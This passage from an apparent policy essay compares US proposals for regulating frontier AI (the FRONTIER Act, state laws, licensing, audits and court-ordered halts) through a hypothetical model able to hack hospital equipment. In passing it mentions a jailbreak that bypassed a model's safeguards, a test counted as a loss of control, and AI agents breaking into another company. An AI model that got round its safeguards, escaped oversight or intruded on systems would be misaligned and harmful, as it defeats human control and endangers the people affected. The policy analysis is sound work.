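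The other provision would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, including any requirement to obtain "approval as a condition of" release. This statutory ban on state licences is stronger than the June disclaimer, but it may not survive Lori Trahan's rewriting of the bill, which would allow stricter state laws, apparently including a state licence. The changes that Lau and colleagues describe would also make the federal bill tougher on incident reports and on AI systems that help to build their successors, but they would remove its clearest promise against licensing.

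In September, Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December on a larger package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

### State laws and where everything stands

California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires developers to register, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related, and says the July bill would override all three.

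The state laws are similar because stricter bills did not pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state proposals up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the best known of the strict bills, in 2024.

The table sorts the main laws and proposals by the effect of official silence.

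| Law or proposal | If the government says nothing | Who can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal's charters | It stays in | Congress or the new authority, by not approving | Framework, no bill |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Advanced development stays paused | Congress, through the ban itself | Introduced in both chambers |
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation | It stays in until the developer has met the programme's terms | Energy Department, if it can withhold a result | Introduced in 2025 |
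| Senate negotiators' draft | Probably goes out; depends on the tests | The government, subject to a court challenge | No text by mid-September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | It goes out | Homeland Security, after certain incidents | Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
| Anthropic's draft | It goes out | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
| FRONTIER Act | It goes out once the developer has filed its papers | Secretary of Commerce | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
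| State frontier laws | It goes out | No approval step | California's in force, New York's from January, Illinois's passed |
| EU AI Act | It goes out | European Commission, for the EU market | Enforceable since August |

### One dangerous model under three systems

Suppose the imaginary company from earlier finishes training a new model on 1 June. Its engineers start using the model that day, and the company plans to sell it from 1 September. The model can take over the software that runs hospital equipment. The company's own tests miss this ability, but a team of specialists would find it in three weeks.

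*Certified Safe* proposes a licence that requires the company to ask the regulator for permission before training, so the regulator already knows about the model. During training, the two sides agree on a list of experiments. The specialists begin on 1 June and find the ability on about 22 June. The regulator refuses approval, and the model stays unreleased without a court case. If the specialists are busy until October, the model stays unreleased in the meantime, whether or not it is dangerous. But if nobody thought to put hospital equipment on the list, the regulator may approve the model, and the company can show its customers an official certificate.

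An audit system like the verification part of the FRONTIER Act gives the government much of the same information as a licence would, but less control. The company's verifier delivered its last regular report in May and owes the next one in November. If it waits until then to study the new model, which launches on 1 September, customers will have used it for two months. If it starts on 1 June and finds the danger on 22 June, it has seven days to send a supplementary report to the company and the Commerce Department. The company replies by 6 July, and the verifier gives its opinion of the reply by 13 July. The company may still sell the model on 1 September. It would have to publish its own risk assessments first, and buyers, insurers and reporters might learn enough from them to make the launch a very bad idea, unless the company blacked out the relevant passage for security reasons.

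Under the court-ordered halt in Anthropic's draft, the evaluator who finds the danger on 22 June must tell the Commerce Department by 25 June. The department's lawyers can then ask a judge to stop the launch. The company can argue that a model it isn't yet selling poses no near-term danger, or that an attack on one hospital would hurt fewer than 50 people. If the judge sides with the department, the launch can be stopped more than two months before it is due. If the judge refuses, or the department never asks, the model goes on sale and no other agency can suspend it.

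Licences, audits and halts all rely on the same three weeks of specialist work. If nobody does that work, a company that needs a licence has to wait, whereas under audits or halts the public is exposed to the risk. The choice therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be and how often officials would make it.

### The practical case against a licence

A licensing law has to define which models need one, and definitions based on computing power age quickly. Suppose that an ability takes C operations today, and that better methods divide the amount needed by r each year. It will fall below a threshold T after

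ln(C/T) / ln(r)

years. If the hospital-hacking model took 5 × 10^26 operations and r is 3, which is an assumed rate, a rival could build its equal with less than 10^26 after about 18 months, and would need no licence.

Weaker rules also rely on thresholds that can become obsolete. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, although it tells them to consider advances in efficiency. If an obsolete threshold misses a dangerous model, neither a licence nor an audit requirement will cover it. Catching a harmless model does more damage under a licence, because the developer has to wait for a decision, while an audit mostly requires it to write reports.

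Qualified examiners are scarce. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act offered the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill leaves most of the work to private verifiers and allows for there being none at first. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, the rules for verifiers would be due in late August. If on 1 January 2028 the department licensed the first verifier able to take a client, the very large developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire one. A licensing office that opened on the same schedule would have to stop all frontier releases until then or allow them without examination.

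Private verifiers have a reason to be lenient if they want to keep a developer as a client. This would remain true under Anthropic's draft, which would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it passed turns out to be unsafe. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries they caused by wilful misconduct. A government examiner wouldn't need to keep developers as clients, but political pressure could also make it lenient.

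An approval standard can also be impossible to meet. In June the government justified its letter partly by a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypasses its safeguards. Anthropic replied that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", as FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports. The company had an interest in saying so, but the problem is real. A licensing office that required a model nobody could jailbreak might approve none, and one that tolerated some jailbreaks would need a defensible way to decide which.

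Models from outside the licensing system weaken a licence further. If open models reach the same ability six months later, holding back the hospital-hacking model delays the threat by six months at most. That could still be very useful, because hospitals could use the time to repair their software. It would be less useful for a model that helps to design a pathogen, since six months is seldom enough to develop a vaccine. An American licence could keep a dangerous foreign model away from American customers, but not from criminals abroad who want to attack American hospitals. An American audit or halt order has the same limit, so this is a reason not to expect much from any national rule.

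Supporters of licensing can answer some of these points. *Certified Safe* argued in 2024 that few models would need approval, because the most capable already cost more than $100 million to train. It also argued that a regulator could check models at the standard steps of development, and that companies would always know more about their models than officials did unless approval forced them to share. This last argument is now somewhat weaker, because the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to a company's records, staff and systems without delaying the model. The shortage of examiners remains the best objection to a licence, but it will matter less if the audits go ahead, because they would train the people a licensing office would need.

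### Remedies that come too late

Timing is the main argument for a licence. Suppose thieves copy the imaginary company's weights on 15 June, a week before the specialists finish. Under the FRONTIER Act the company must report the theft within 72 hours of learning of it. The report might help hospitals prepare, but a secretary or judge would have nothing left to halt. An emergency order would bind the company, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, and it would cover modified versions of the model, but it would not stop a thief overseas.

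A licence to release would also come too late, because the theft happened before the company applied for one. Only a licence to train would have helped, by letting the regulator inspect the company's security before the weights existed. Congress could get part of this benefit by setting security standards with heavy fines, and the FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to explain how they protect unpublished weights. But fines work best on companies that expect to be caught and can still pay, and the damage from a theft could greatly exceed the fine.

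Releasing a model's weights may be the largest single decision a developer makes about it, and it can happen in one afternoon. The FRONTIER Act treats such a release as a possible "substantial modification", which would require a new report, but the report can appear on the same day as the weights. Requiring developers to give notice 30 days before publishing weights would be much more useful. It still wouldn't be a licence, because a developer that heard nothing back could go ahead.

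The weaker rules deal with harm during internal use better than their reputation suggests. OpenAI's July test would probably have counted as a loss of control, so the 72-hour duty would have applied. Large developers would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months, and an emergency order could stop a test. A licence to release a model would have done none of this. However, the bill still depends on somebody noticing the harm, and a summary every three months could come too late when agents can break into another company within days.

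The thresholds leave out most of the accidents that are likely to happen. Baker Botts points out that no recently disclosed incident caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Both emergency powers depend on the risk of a disaster rather than on past damage, so a small accident could serve as evidence of a larger danger. But if an AI agent shut down one hospital and three patients died, a judge applying Anthropic's draft might well decide that the model posed no near-term risk to more than 50 people and let it stay on sale. That outcome would do more than almost any other to persuade the public that weak rules had failed.

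### A substitute or a first stage

Before such an accident, the proposals that don't require a licence seem to offer most of what people asked for. Voters told pollsters they wanted independent tests and a government able to block a dangerous model, and the FRONTIER Act provides both. Large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits, according to Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat whom Saxena quotes. The main disputes are about other matters. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the override of state laws and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations, but not to the lack of a licence.

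The same bill would also create much of what a licensing office needs: a register of developers, a definition of acceptable risk, trained examiners, a report on every new model and an official with the power to suspend one. Congress would only have to add that a developer may not release a model until its verifier is satisfied to turn the bill into a licensing law.

The Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the system might try to impose a licence without Congress. The bill tells her to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. She could require every framework to include a promise not to release a model against the verifier's advice, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day for breaking it. A court might find that Congress had never authorised a licence by this route, especially under the major questions doctrine, but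 the bill gives her a stronger legal basis than any existing law does. One sentence forbidding officials to make release depend on approval would rule this out, and the bill already contains a very similar one for the states.

The history of drug regulation suggests that a system that could easily be turned into licensing can go a long time without becoming it. The 1938 law required drug makers to submit applications to FDA examiners and let the agency object, but Congress waited 24 years before requiring the agency's approval. A developer that fears licensing might reasonably accept the risk of a similar change, since the alternative is to rely on section 3(c) while officials improvise. However, serious accidents may come sooner in AI than they did in medicine. If a model caused deaths after a verifier had warned against it for months, Congress would have a named company, a dated warning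 and a remedy that is easy to draft, which is to make the verifier's opinion binding.
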